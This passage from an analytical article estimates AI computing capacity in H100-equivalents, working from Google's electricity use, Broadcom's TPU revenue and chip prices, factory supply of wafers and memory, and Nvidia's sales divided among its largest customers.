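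Munroe then updated the count to 2013 using two other clues. Google's total spending on data centres by the end of that year would be three or four times its total by 2010, and the company had contracts for more than 300 MW of power at just three sites. He guessed 1.8 to 2.4 million servers. The contracts may be weak evidence, because Munroe took them from Google's page on clean energy. If they were for wind farms, 300 MW would be the turbines' maximum output, and wind farms typically average about a third of their maximum. The steady-growth calculation gives about 1.7 million servers for the end of 2013, which supports the lower end of his range fairly well.

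The first step, converting annual electricity use into average power, is the easiest to get wrong. A post from 2017 converted 5.7 TWh a year into "about 1 gigawatt" and from that estimated that Google had 5 million servers. Dividing 5.7 TWh by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 650 MW, which would be enough for about 3.3 million servers at the post's implied 200 W each. Taking off 10% for facility overhead leaves just under 3 million. Wikipedia's *Google data centers* cites a July 2016 estimate of 2.5 million from the research firm Gartner, which is much closer to the corrected count than to the post's.

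### Google's electricity use in 2025

Google now publishes its electricity use every year. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) reports that Google's data centres used 42 TWh in 2025, 38.4% more than in 2024. Their average power was 4.8 GW, about 22 times Koomey's estimate for 2010.

Two other sources give slightly larger totals. New Project Media's *ORIGINATION* (2026) gives 43.6 TWh for the whole company, of which data centres used more than 97%. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* gives 44.05 TWh for the company's parent, Alphabet, but includes all kinds of energy, such as natural gas and vehicle fuel. Confusing the three totals now changes the figure by only about 5%, but in 2010, treating the company's total as the data centres' would have inflated the server count by 11 to 25%.

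Google's *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud* gives an average PUE of 1.10. Applied to 4.8 GW, it leaves roughly 4.4 GW for computing equipment. (This may remove slightly too much, because Alphabet's emissions accounts treat the overhead electricity at leased data centres separately.)

A server count based on the old figure of 200 W per server would mean very little. For 4.4 GW, it would be 22 million servers, but a single Nvidia GB200 accelerator, with its share of the server around it, draws more than 1,800 W. No single wattage is typical of a fleet that mixes such machines with disk drives and ordinary web servers.

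### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates AI developers' computing power by dividing their electrical power among generations of chips. It applies this method to OpenAI, which disclosed using 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

These gigawatt figures differ from the averages that Koomey and Munroe used. Epoch AI believes they most likely describe the maximum draw of the computing equipment, excluding cooling. It gives a 10% chance that they cover whole facilities, in which case OpenAI would have had just over a million H100e at the end of 2025.

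Epoch AI next estimates which chips OpenAI added each year. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that its additions matched the mix of chips Nvidia had sold half a quarter to two quarters earlier, which allows time for installation. Each chip's share of that mix has to be measured by power. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia sells a million H100s that need 1,500 W each and a million older A100s that need 1,000 W each. The H100s account for 60% of the power, so a developer that added 100 MW that year added 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s.

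Epoch AI then converts each block of megawatts into chips, and the chips into H100e. The watts per chip include its share of the server and an allowance, typically 14%, for other equipment such as network switches. Its inputs give these rates:

| Hardware | Watts per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1,453 | 688 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 | 754 |
| Google TPUs, v5 and later | varies | 1,009 |
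| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 | 1,211 |

The earlier figure of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2025 comes from this method, and has a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI checked it against the company's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing an estimated year-end spending rate by the rental price of a chip gave 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less closely for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending, though the intervals overlap. This is a better test than the one available for Koomey in 2011, because power and spending are separate evidence.

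The estimate for Anthropic is less certain because its power figure came from a competitor. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this powered Amazon's Trainium2 chips and the rest a mixture of Nvidia chips and TPUs, for an average of 865 H100e per megawatt and a total of 1.19 million H100e. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the median estimate by only 15%. The power figure is more doubtful because it would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, while Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips.

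### The same power at very different speeds

The chip model matters a good deal, even between neighbouring generations. A hundred megawatts supports about 69,000 H100e if the chips are H100s, and 121,000 if they are GB200s. An analyst who knew OpenAI's power use exactly but guessed the wrong generation could be off by a factor of 1.8.

Over longer periods the differences are much larger. In the mid-2010s, Google's *Data centers get fit on efficiency* stated that the company got more than 3.5 times as much computing from the same electricity as five years earlier. Google's *2025 Environmental Report* states that Ironwood (TPUv7) is 30 times as power-efficient as the first TPU that Google offered to cloud customers, in 2018.

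Power use alone is now a poor guide to computing speed. Epoch AI's *Google Bristow* (2026) uses satellite images to help estimate that a data centre in Virginia has 238 MW of computing equipment, which is close to what all of Google drew in 2010. Bristow's chips have a peak of about 4.15 × 10^20 operations per second. Koomey's 900,000 servers, at 53 gigaFLOP/s each, would have had a peak of about 4.8 × 10^16, so Bristow's is nearly 9,000 times higher. Part of that ratio comes from comparing 8-bit operations with 64-bit ones, but most of the increase would not show up in electricity use.

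Electricity totals also combine very different kinds of work. Google told reporters in 2011 that an average search used 0.3 watt-hours and that it handled more than a billion searches a day. Glanz calculated from these figures that search accounted for only about 12.5 MW of the 260 MW total. YouTube, Gmail, advertising and the offices used the rest. Storage is a particular problem because a disk drive uses electricity all day but adds almost nothing to a fleet's FLOP/s. Koomey cited anecdotal evidence that 10 to 30% of the servers in many data centres were still using electricity but no longer did any useful work.

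For Google in 2025, this method gives a wide range of estimates. If TPUs had used all 4.4 GW at their rated power, Google would have had about 4.4 million H100e in operation. If half the power had gone to ordinary servers, storage and networking, it would have had 2.2 million. Google does not publish the split. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Google had 3.4 million H100e in operation at the end of the year, which would need about 3.4 GW at rated power. That is possible, since Google's consumption was growing fast and the year-end draw was probably above the 4.4 GW average. The electricity total is not enough to derive this estimate, which Epoch AI made by counting Google's chips.

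## Estimating Google's own chips from its supplier's revenue

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, but the number can be estimated from its main supplier's revenue. Google designs the overall architecture of a TPU. Broadcom, an American chip company, works out the physical design, orders the chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and sells them to Google. As a public company, Broadcom reports its revenue from AI chips every quarter and takes questions about it from stock analysts. The estimate requires working out how much of that revenue comes from Google and how much Google pays for one TPU.

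Analysts were already studying Broadcom's accounts with this in mind in 2023. That August, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Broadcom’s Google TPU Revenue Explosion, Networking Boom, VMWare Integration*, ranked Broadcom second only to Nvidia in revenue from AI chips. The fullest public version of the calculation is now Epoch AI's:

*Broadcom's AI chip revenue × share from custom accelerators × Google's share ÷ average price per TPU = number of TPUs*

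Multiplying by the speed of each chip then gives H100e.

### From Broadcom's revenue to Google's spending

Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024 and almost exactly $20 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended on 2 November 2025. Part of this came from networking chips, which connect accelerators to one another. The rest came from accelerators that Broadcom develops for particular customers, which it calls XPUs. These include Google's TPUs and the chips that Broadcom makes for Meta. Broadcom's executives have told analysts that XPUs bring in about 65 to 70% of the AI revenue. That implies XPU revenue of about $8 to 8.5 billion in fiscal 2024 and, at 65%, about $13 billion in fiscal 2025.

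For 2024, Epoch AI could subtract what the other large customer, Meta, reported spending with Broadcom, about $987 million. That leaves $7 to 7.5 billion for Google.

Epoch AI estimated Google's 2025 TPU purchases in three ways. Google's capital expenditure rose by about 75% that year, and if its TPU purchases grew as fast, they came to $12 or 13 billion. If Google accounted for about 90% of Broadcom's XPU revenue, as some estimates suggest, the figure is about $12 billion. Other analysts' models give $11 to 13 billion.

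These estimates agree partly because the other analysts also start from Broadcom's revenue. The top of the range is also too high, since $13 billion would be all of Broadcom's XPU revenue and leave nothing for Meta. Even so, Google's spending is probably the most reliable part of the estimate. Raising its share of XPU revenue from 85% to 95% only increases the result from $11.1 billion to $12.4 billion.

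Google's own accounts would be a much worse starting point. Its capital expenditure in 2025 was $91.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*, so TPUs made up only about 13% of it. The rest went on land, buildings, networking, ordinary servers, Nvidia chips and the equipment around each TPU, and an estimator would have to guess all these costs to work out the spending on TPUs.

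### The price of a TPU

Google and Broadcom do not publish prices either. Epoch AI therefore estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit.

The production cost has four parts. The first is the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Its cost depends on the price of a wafer, the number of dies that fit on it, and the share of those dies that work. The second is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the die and priced per gigabyte. The third is packaging, in which TSMC joins the die and the memory using a process called CoWoS. The fourth is auxiliary costs for the circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing.

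Memory costs far more than the logic die, the part of the chip that computes. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* itemises an Nvidia chip by the same method and finds $2,900 for memory, $1,100 for packaging, and less than 15% of the total for the logic die. Epoch AI also estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025 for all the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon combined. An error in the price of memory therefore distorts the estimate more than the same percentage error in the price of a wafer.

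Broadcom's gross margin is the share of the selling price that remains after production costs:

*price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)*

At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI considers margins of 50% to 65% plausible, which would put the price between $2,000 and about $2,860.

Its evidence for the margin is mostly remarks by Broadcom's executives. In early 2024 the chief executive, Hock Tan, said custom chips could earn about the same margin as the company as a whole, then around 75%. In 2025 Broadcom consistently said their margin was lower than that, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. Early in 2026 an analyst suggested 45 to 50%. Tan firmly disagreed, and Epoch AI takes his answer to mean 60 to 65%.

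The model gives these costs and prices for the four latest generations it covers:

| Chip | Cost to make | Price to Google | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
| TPU v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| TPU v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| TPU v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

Outside estimates mostly agree. A semiconductor research firm put the v5e at $3,000, the v5p at $6,000 and the v6e at $4,000. For the v7, an analyst estimated $13,000 and the news site The Information reported $12,000, but the research firm gave only $8,000. At Epoch AI's estimated production costs, a price of $8,000 would leave Broadcom a margin of 31 to 43%, below even the range that Tan rejected. The $8,000 figure looks too low unless the v7 is much cheaper to make than Epoch AI thinks.

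These prices are for the chip module alone. A finished rack also contains host computers, cables and power equipment. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, value 400,000 v7 chips in finished racks at about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Dividing Google's $12 billion by this per-chip rack price gives fewer than half as many chips as the module prices do.

### What $12 billion buys

Epoch AI's H100e conversion rates correspond to peak 8-bit speeds of 0.39 petaFLOP/s for the v5e, 0.92 for the v5p, 1.84 for the v6e and 4.6 for the v7, compared with 1.98 for the H100.

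Other accounts of the chips support these speeds. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* also gives 4.6 petaFLOP/s for the v7. Patel and colleagues report that the v6e has twice the peak speed of the v5p. They also report that the v7 is about 10% slower than Nvidia's GB200; by Epoch AI's rates, the gap is 8%.

The next table shows what Google would have got for $12 billion if it had spent the whole amount on one model at the median price.

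| Chip | H100e per chip | Chips for $12 billion | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 0.20 | 4.4 million | 0.9 million |
| TPU v5p | 0.46 | 2.0 million | 0.9 million |
| TPU v6e | 0.93 | 2.9 million | 2.7 million |
| TPU v7 | 2.33 | 1.0 million | 2.3 million |

If Google spent $12 billion on v6e and v7 chips, it could have bought anywhere from 1 million chips, if all were v7, to 2.9 million, if all were v6e. The total computing power is less uncertain, because the v7 costs about three times as much as the v6e and is two and a half times as fast. It is between 2.3 and 2.7 million H100e, whatever the split between the two models.

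This is convenient for 2025, when Google bought mainly these two models, but it fails if the purchases may have included the v5e, which costs about a third less than the v6e and is only about a fifth as fast. If half of the $12 billion went to v5e chips instead of v6e, the number of chips would rise by a quarter and the computing power would fall by a third.

Computing power costs about $13,600 per H100e for the v5e and $12,900 for the v5p, but $4,400 for the v6e and $5,200 for the v7. The total therefore depends mostly on when Google moved from the v5 generation to the v6e.

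Patel and colleagues attribute the jump to a design change. The part of a TPU that multiplies matrices is a square grid of small arithmetic units. For the v6e, Google enlarged each grid from 128 × 128 to 256 × 256, which quadrupled the number of units. The chip stayed on the same TSMC process as the v5p and had a similar area.

Google's spending can't be compared directly with that of a company that buys from Nvidia, because Google gets more computing power per dollar. The same $12 billion would have bought only about 0.8 million H100e at Epoch AI's price of $37,000 for a B200. The gap is smaller when the cost of operating the chip and everything around it is included. Patel and colleagues estimate that, on this basis, a v7 costs Google about 44% less than a GB200.

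Measuring TPUs in H100e may also slightly understate their computing power. Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia advertises speeds its chips cannot sustain, and that chips of the H100's generation reached only about 80% of their advertised peak even in tests designed to maximise speed. They believe TPUs come closer to their peak on real AI models, at least when the customer's engineers know the hardware well.

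### Guessing the mix of generations

Google reveals little about how many TPUs of each generation it orders. Epoch AI estimates these numbers from industry reports, conversations with people who know the TPU business, and the dates when Google made each model available to cloud customers.

Those people said that a TPU production line tends to switch quickly from one model to the next. Nvidia, by contrast, makes old and new generations side by side for several quarters. The cheaper TPUs for running AI and the larger ones for training are replaced on separate schedules, so the v6e replaced the v5e while the v5p was still in production. Production also begins before Google announces a chip. Broadcom was making significant numbers of v5e chips several months before Google offered a preview of the v5e in August 2023.

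For each quarter, Epoch AI's Monte Carlo estimate draws a share for each generation, scales the shares to add up to 100%, and divides Google's spending by the average price of that mix.

Epoch AI has already had to change the mix once, in January 2026, after experts commented on the model. It assumed faster changeovers and slightly lower margins. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5% and their total cost by 3%, but their computing power rose by 36%, because Epoch AI now assigned more of the spending to v6e chips instead of v5e. This is the same failure as in the $12 billion example, but in a real estimate, and checking only the number of chips would barely have revealed it.

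### Four million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025

After the revision, Epoch AI's quarterly figures from late 2022 to 2 November 2025 add up to the following totals:

| Generation | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v4i and v4 | 0.29 million | 0.04 million |
| TPU v5e | 2.36 million | 0.47 million |
| TPU v5p | 0.66 million | 0.31 million |
| TPU v6e | 2.26 million | 2.10 million |
| TPU v7 | 0.08 million | 0.19 million |
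| All | 5.66 million | 3.10 million |

The v5e is the most common TPU in the table, with 42% of the chips, but it provides only 15% of the computing power. The v6e provides 68%. The table leaves out TPUs from before late 2022, but this hardly changes the total computing power, because a million extra v4 chips would add only 0.14 million H100e.

Epoch AI estimates that Google had almost 4 million H100e of TPUs at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Each H100e has a peak of about 2 petaFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, so the total peak is nearly 8 zettaFLOP/s. Google also owns Nvidia chips, which need a different method.

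The rise from 3.1 million to almost 4 million H100e in two months is consistent with Broadcom's revenue. October's shipments were about 0.3 million H100e. Broadcom's AI revenue in the quarter that began in November was $8.4 billion, according to TrendForce, about 30% more than in the previous quarter. If TPU shipments grew by the same percentage, November and December added 0.8 million H100e, for a total of 3.9 million.

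The interval may be too narrow. Without the January revision, which was made in response to one round of expert comments, the median would be about 2.9 million instead of almost 4 million, and would fall below the bottom of the interval. The present mix is presumably better than the old one, but it is based on the same kind of evidence.

Broadcom's TPU shipments have grown quickly since then. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates that the company shipped roughly 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e, in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 65% more chips and twice as much computing power as in the second quarter. One quarter's shipments therefore equaled half of all the TPUs Google had at the end of 2025.

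These figures imply an average of 2.5 H100e per chip in the third quarter and about 2.1 in the second. The second-quarter average could come from a mixture of v7 and v6e chips. The third-quarter average is higher than the v7's 2.33, so unless rounding explains the difference, the shipments included some newer, faster chips. Broadcom began shipping a newer model, the TPU 8i, according to its *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

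The revenue Broadcom reported on that call allows another check. Its AI revenue for the three months to 2 August was $16.7 billion, and XPUs accounted for 73% of it, or $12.2 billion. At $12,000 each, 800,000 TPUs would cost $9.6 billion, about 79% of the XPU revenue. The result is plausible, though the two quarters may not cover exactly the same months. HSBC had forecast that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026.

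Forecasts of TPU production for 2026 look high by comparison. The Next Web gives 4.3 million chips, and Peddie reports that forecasts had risen from about 2 million to about 4 million. If Broadcom shipped as many TPUs in the first quarter as in the second, it would have to ship 2.5 million in the fourth to reach 4.3 million. That is three times its third-quarter figure, but Broadcom expected its AI revenue to grow by only 30%. The forecasts may include chips from other suppliers, or chips that were still in production at the end of the year.

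### TPUs for other companies, and TPUs from other suppliers

Until the end of 2025, an estimator could assume that nearly all of Broadcom's TPUs were Google's. That is now a bad assumption, mainly because of Anthropic.

In October 2025, Google and Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million TPUs. Patel and colleagues report that Broadcom would sell 400,000 v7 chips directly to Anthropic and that Anthropic would rent the other 600,000 through Google Cloud. The rented chips add 1.4 million H100e to Google's fleet. The chips Anthropic buys, worth 0.9 million H100e, are not part of that fleet, but Broadcom does not list them separately in its accounts.

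The direct sales may be larger by now. Broadcom told analysts in September 2026 that it was delivering a gigawatt of v7 chips to Anthropic that year. A v7 is rated at 960 W. If servers and other equipment raise the total by about as much as they do for Nvidia's chips, each v7 needs 1.7 to 1.9 kW, and a gigawatt would supply 520,000 to 600,000 of them. Assigning them all to Google would overstate the growth of its fleet by 1.2 to 1.4 million H100e.

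It is also unclear who owns these chips. Broadcom arranged $35 billion of financing for Anthropic's gigawatt of capacity with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Depending on the terms, a group of investors could legally own the chips.

The problem will grow, because Broadcom expects to supply Anthropic with another 5 gigawatts of TPUs in 2027. Anthropic had bought no TPUs directly before the 2025 deal, but Tan said the 2027 supply would make it a larger customer for custom chips than Google. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) predicts that Anthropic will use more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029.

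Google has also begun to resell TPUs itself. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* (2026) quotes Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief of Google's parent company, as saying that deliveries to customers' own data centres began in the second quarter of 2026, with most of the revenue to follow in 2027. Google will therefore ship some of the chips it buys from Broadcom to customers and hold others in inventory until they are sold. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) names Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as TPU customers. To subtract the right number of chips, an estimator would have to know which of these customers bought them and which are only renting.

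The price per chip has become less certain too. Broadcom's sales to Anthropic include finished racks, so dividing $10 billion of rack sales by a chip price of $12,000 would give 833,000 chips instead of 400,000. Broadcom also had six XPU customers by September 2026, including OpenAI, whose first chip had just started shipping. Its finance chief, Amie Thuener, expected the company's gross margin to fall to 73%, from 78% a year earlier, partly because XPUs contain more and more memory. If the margin on TPUs is falling as well, an estimator who uses the old margin will overestimate the price of TPUs and undercount them.

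Google is buying from more suppliers. The Taiwanese company MediaTek helped develop the TPU 8t, the eighth-generation training chip, and The Next Web reports talks with the American chip designer Marvell about further chips. MediaTek's share of the supply was probably still small in the third quarter of 2026, since Tan said that Broadcom was shipping its eighth-generation TPU ahead of MediaTek's. Tan was talking about a competitor, but he had little reason to make up a claim that Google could easily contradict.

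The effect should be larger in 2027. According to East Money's *郭明錤：谷歌已削减了2027年博通设计的TPU 8i系列出货量约100万台* (2026), the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo found in November 2026 that Google had cut its 2027 orders for Broadcom's TPU 8i series by about a million chips, or 20%. Most of the cut fell on the more expensive version. Google also planned to buy more chips designed with MediaTek, according to Sina's *郭明錤：谷歌将明年博通设计TPU出货量下调20%，计划增加联发科份额* (2026). Anyone following only Broadcom's revenue could mistake this change of supplier for a slowdown in Google's growth. MediaTek also publishes accounts, so estimators could repeat the calculation for it, but they would need another set of prices and would have to estimate another unknown margin.

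Google has also sped up its releases, from about one TPU every two years to two in one year, according to Peddie's *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI*. With more models in production at once, an estimator has more shares to guess.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

Factory output provides a separate check on the number of TPUs. Every TPU needs part of an advanced silicon wafer, capacity on a packaging line, and high-bandwidth memory. Few companies supply any of these, and outsiders can estimate their total output. Google's share of that output limits how many chips it can have received.

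Epoch AI estimates wafer supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from each manufacturing process by a price per wafer. In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $6.64 billion from the 3-nanometre process used to make the v7. At about $20,000 per wafer, that is 332,000 wafers, about 11% more than the 300,000 estimated by the research firm SemiAnalysis. For packaging, Epoch AI uses analysts' reports that TSMC could process 35,000 to 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. For memory, it uses manufacturers' sales, which the American manufacturer Micron put at $18 billion worldwide in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

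The memory figures are the easiest check to apply. Patel and colleagues report that a v7 has as much memory as a GB200, and Epoch AI put the memory in Nvidia's B200 at $2,900. If the 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 were all v7 chips, they needed about $2.3 billion of memory. This is possible, since world sales were about $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. A claim that Google bought 10 million such chips in 2025 would fail the same check, because they would have needed $29 billion of memory, more than four-fifths of the world's supply, in a year when Nvidia was also selling millions of accelerators.

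The test also helps to check forecasts, which disagree widely. For 2028, Peddie gives 7 million TPUs and The Next Web more than 35 million, while TechSpot reports a forecast by the Taiwanese firm Fubon of 12 to 15 million chips of the ninth generation alone. At $2,900 per chip, the memory for 35 million chips would cost about $100 billion, nearly three times world sales of such memory in 2025. The 35 million forecast is possible only if memory production grows very fast and Google gets a large part of it.

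Component supplies set an upper limit on the number of chips, but estimating how many each customer receives requires knowing its share. Analysts sometimes learn these shares from the supply chain. Early in 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that Amazon would receive 1.1 million of its Trainium2 chips that year. In February 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed" in total. SemiAnalysis's production figures suggest that about 80% of these, or 1.1 million, dated from 2025. Epoch AI's first estimate, which relied mainly on the data centres that house the chips, was 2.5 million in total, about 1.8 times Amazon's number, which Epoch AI now uses.

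For TPUs, the factory check is only partly independent of the revenue model. Epoch AI estimates the total supply of wafers, packaging and memory from the figures of companies other than Broadcom. But it calculates Google's share of that supply from its own count of TPUs, so an error in the count carries over into the share. It also uses wafer and memory prices to estimate both the supply of components and the cost of a TPU. If memory costs more per gigabyte than Epoch AI assumes, a given sum in memory sales represents fewer gigabytes, and a given sum in Broadcom's revenue represents fewer TPUs. Both estimates would then be too high, and comparing them would not expose the mistake.

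TSMC finishes a chip's wafer about ten weeks before the sale and packages the chip about eight weeks before. Epoch AI therefore assigns two-thirds of the packaging for a quarter's sales to the previous quarter. Because of this delay, analysts who follow the factories can see chips a quarter before they appear in Broadcom's revenue. But if they compare packaging and sales in the same quarter when production is growing by 65% in a quarter, as You estimates for TPUs in mid-2026, they could wrongly conclude that many chips had gone missing.

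## Dividing Nvidia's sales among its largest customers

Google also owns Nvidia chips, and Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rely on them for most of their AI computing. Nvidia has far more customers than Broadcom, so estimators can use its revenue to work out how many chips it sold but not who has them. They first calculate how many chips Nvidia sold in total from its revenue, the mix of chips it was selling and their prices. Then they divide that total among customers, using Nvidia's remarks to investors, analysts' estimates and the customers' own spending.

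### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and separates computing from networking equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data starts from the computing revenue, which came to $263.5 billion between February 2022 and October 2025. Nvidia earned about 81% of this in the last seven quarters, so mistakes about recent chips matter far more than those about older chips. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services.

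Nvidia does not regularly publish revenue by chip model, but its executives usually say enough to estimate it. They put sales of Blackwell, the generation after the H100, at $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025. In the next quarter, Blackwell brought in nearly 70% of computing revenue. Epoch AI divides each model's revenue by a range of prices:

| Chip | Assumed price |
|---|---|
| A100 | $10,000–15,000 |
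| H100 and H200 ("Hopper") in 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 in 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20, a slower chip for China, in 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 (Blackwell, from mid-2025) | $38,000–49,000 |

At the B200's price, the first $11 billion of Blackwell revenue would have bought between 260,000 and 330,000 chips.

The ranges are wide partly because Nvidia sells some chips on their own and others inside finished servers. According to one cost breakdown, a server with eight H100s sold for 38% more than the chips alone. But most customers got their servers from other manufacturers, so Nvidia's average revenue per chip should be much closer to the price of the chip alone. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the price of a 72-chip Blackwell rack at $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, but that includes networking equipment, which Nvidia counts separately.

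### Testing the model against Jensen Huang's figures

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave totals for the chips the company had shipped outside China through October.

| Generation | Huang's figure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |

Huang said 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting each die as a GPU. A Blackwell chip contains two dies, so the correct count is 3 million chips. Each chip is worth about 2.5 H100e, so mistaking the 6 million for whole chips would overstate the total by about 7.5 million H100e, more than any company owned at the time.

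The model's total of 6.84 million chips is only 2% below Huang's 7 million. But the model includes too many of the slower chips and too few of the faster ones, so its total in H100e is about 7% too low.

Rounding doesn't explain the shortfall in Blackwells, because the model's 2.54 million chips contain 5.1 million dies, which Huang would presumably have rounded to five million, not six. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set its Blackwell prices too high. Neither error alone seems to be enough. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent roughly $8 billion, which would buy about 210,000 Blackwells, less than half of the missing 460,000. Moving that revenue to Blackwell and lowering the average Blackwell price from $39,000 to $36,000 would account for the full shortfall, and $36,000 is well within the range for a B200.

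Nvidia may also have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell variants than the model assumes, including the B100, which Epoch AI counts as a B200. The number of chips should then be higher, but they would be slower on average, so the total in H100e would rise by less than the chip count.

The Hopper figure is a fairly weak test of the model. Huang also said that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from those 4 million chips, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, which would be about 5 million chips at that price. The extra revenue could come from server parts, from a cheaper chip called the L40 that the model leaves out, or from Huang's rounding. Epoch AI also raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's chip count, so its estimate depends partly on the figure it is being compared with. The Blackwell comparison is probably a better guide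 to the model's accuracy.

### Who bought them

Nvidia's regulatory filings disclose the shares of its largest direct customers, without naming them. Many of these are companies such as Dell and Supermicro that build servers for someone else. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data therefore relies on what Nvidia tells investors about the final buyers:

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's description of the buyers | Share of data-centre revenue |
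|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers | About 45% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% |
| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers | Just under 50% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% |
| January 2026 | Top five cloud providers and hyperscalers | Slightly over 50% |

The share is almost constant, but the last row covers a larger group of companies. Epoch AI counts Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle as the large cloud providers, and the last row adds Meta, which has no cloud business. If Meta bought about 13% of Nvidia's data-centre products, the five companies' combined share fell from more than 60% in mid-2025 to "slightly over 50%" in January 2026. This fits Nvidia's statement that its other customers had led growth that quarter.

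Bloomberg's estimates, from January 2025, give each customer's share of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes gaming chips. The research firm Omdia estimated how many AI chips each company bought in 2024. The last two columns give Epoch AI's approximate figures for each customer's share of data-centre revenue.

| Company | Bloomberg | Omdia | Epoch AI, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
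| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | Not given | 125,000 | 5% | 7–8% |

Data-centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so Bloomberg's figure of 19% of total revenue for Microsoft becomes 19 ÷ 0.88, or about 21.6% of data-centre revenue. Bloomberg's figures for the four customers add up to 41.4% of total revenue and 47% of data-centre revenue, which is close to what Nvidia itself has said.

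Omdia's counts need more adjustment. Its total for Nvidia's sales was much lower than Epoch AI's, possibly because Omdia's total covered only part of the year. Epoch AI scales the five companies' shares to add up to 45% of Nvidia's revenue, keeping the ratios between them. This gives Microsoft 18% and Meta 8.4%, reasonably near Bloomberg's figures. Meta may have bought more than Omdia estimated. In January 2024 it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, about 12.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of Hopper sales, but it never confirmed that it had done so.

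The shares for 2025 are less certain, because both analysts' estimates were already old. They also matter more, because Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. Epoch AI looked for shares that would fit Nvidia's remarks, which put the four large cloud providers at about 50%, compared with less than 45% in the 2024 figures. It attributed the increase partly to Oracle, which was expanding fast, and partly to Amazon and Google. For the quarter ending January 2026, it reduced all the shares until the five companies' total was 53%.

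The division between Amazon and Google is mostly guesswork. Bloomberg's latest figures gave Amazon a larger share, but Epoch AI treats the two about equally. Both companies were also making more of their own chips, so they could have bought fewer from Nvidia, but news reports make a large cut unlikely. The Information reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year. Some of these orders were later delayed or cancelled, but the companies presumably bought other Nvidia chips as well.

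A company's share of revenue also isn't quite its share of chips, because the largest customers pay less. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers get servers for 5 to 10% less than smaller cloud companies do. If *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* is their discount, the average price is (1 − *hd*) times the full price, while hyperscalers pay (1 − *d*) times the full price. For each dollar, they therefore get more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of:

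*(1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)*

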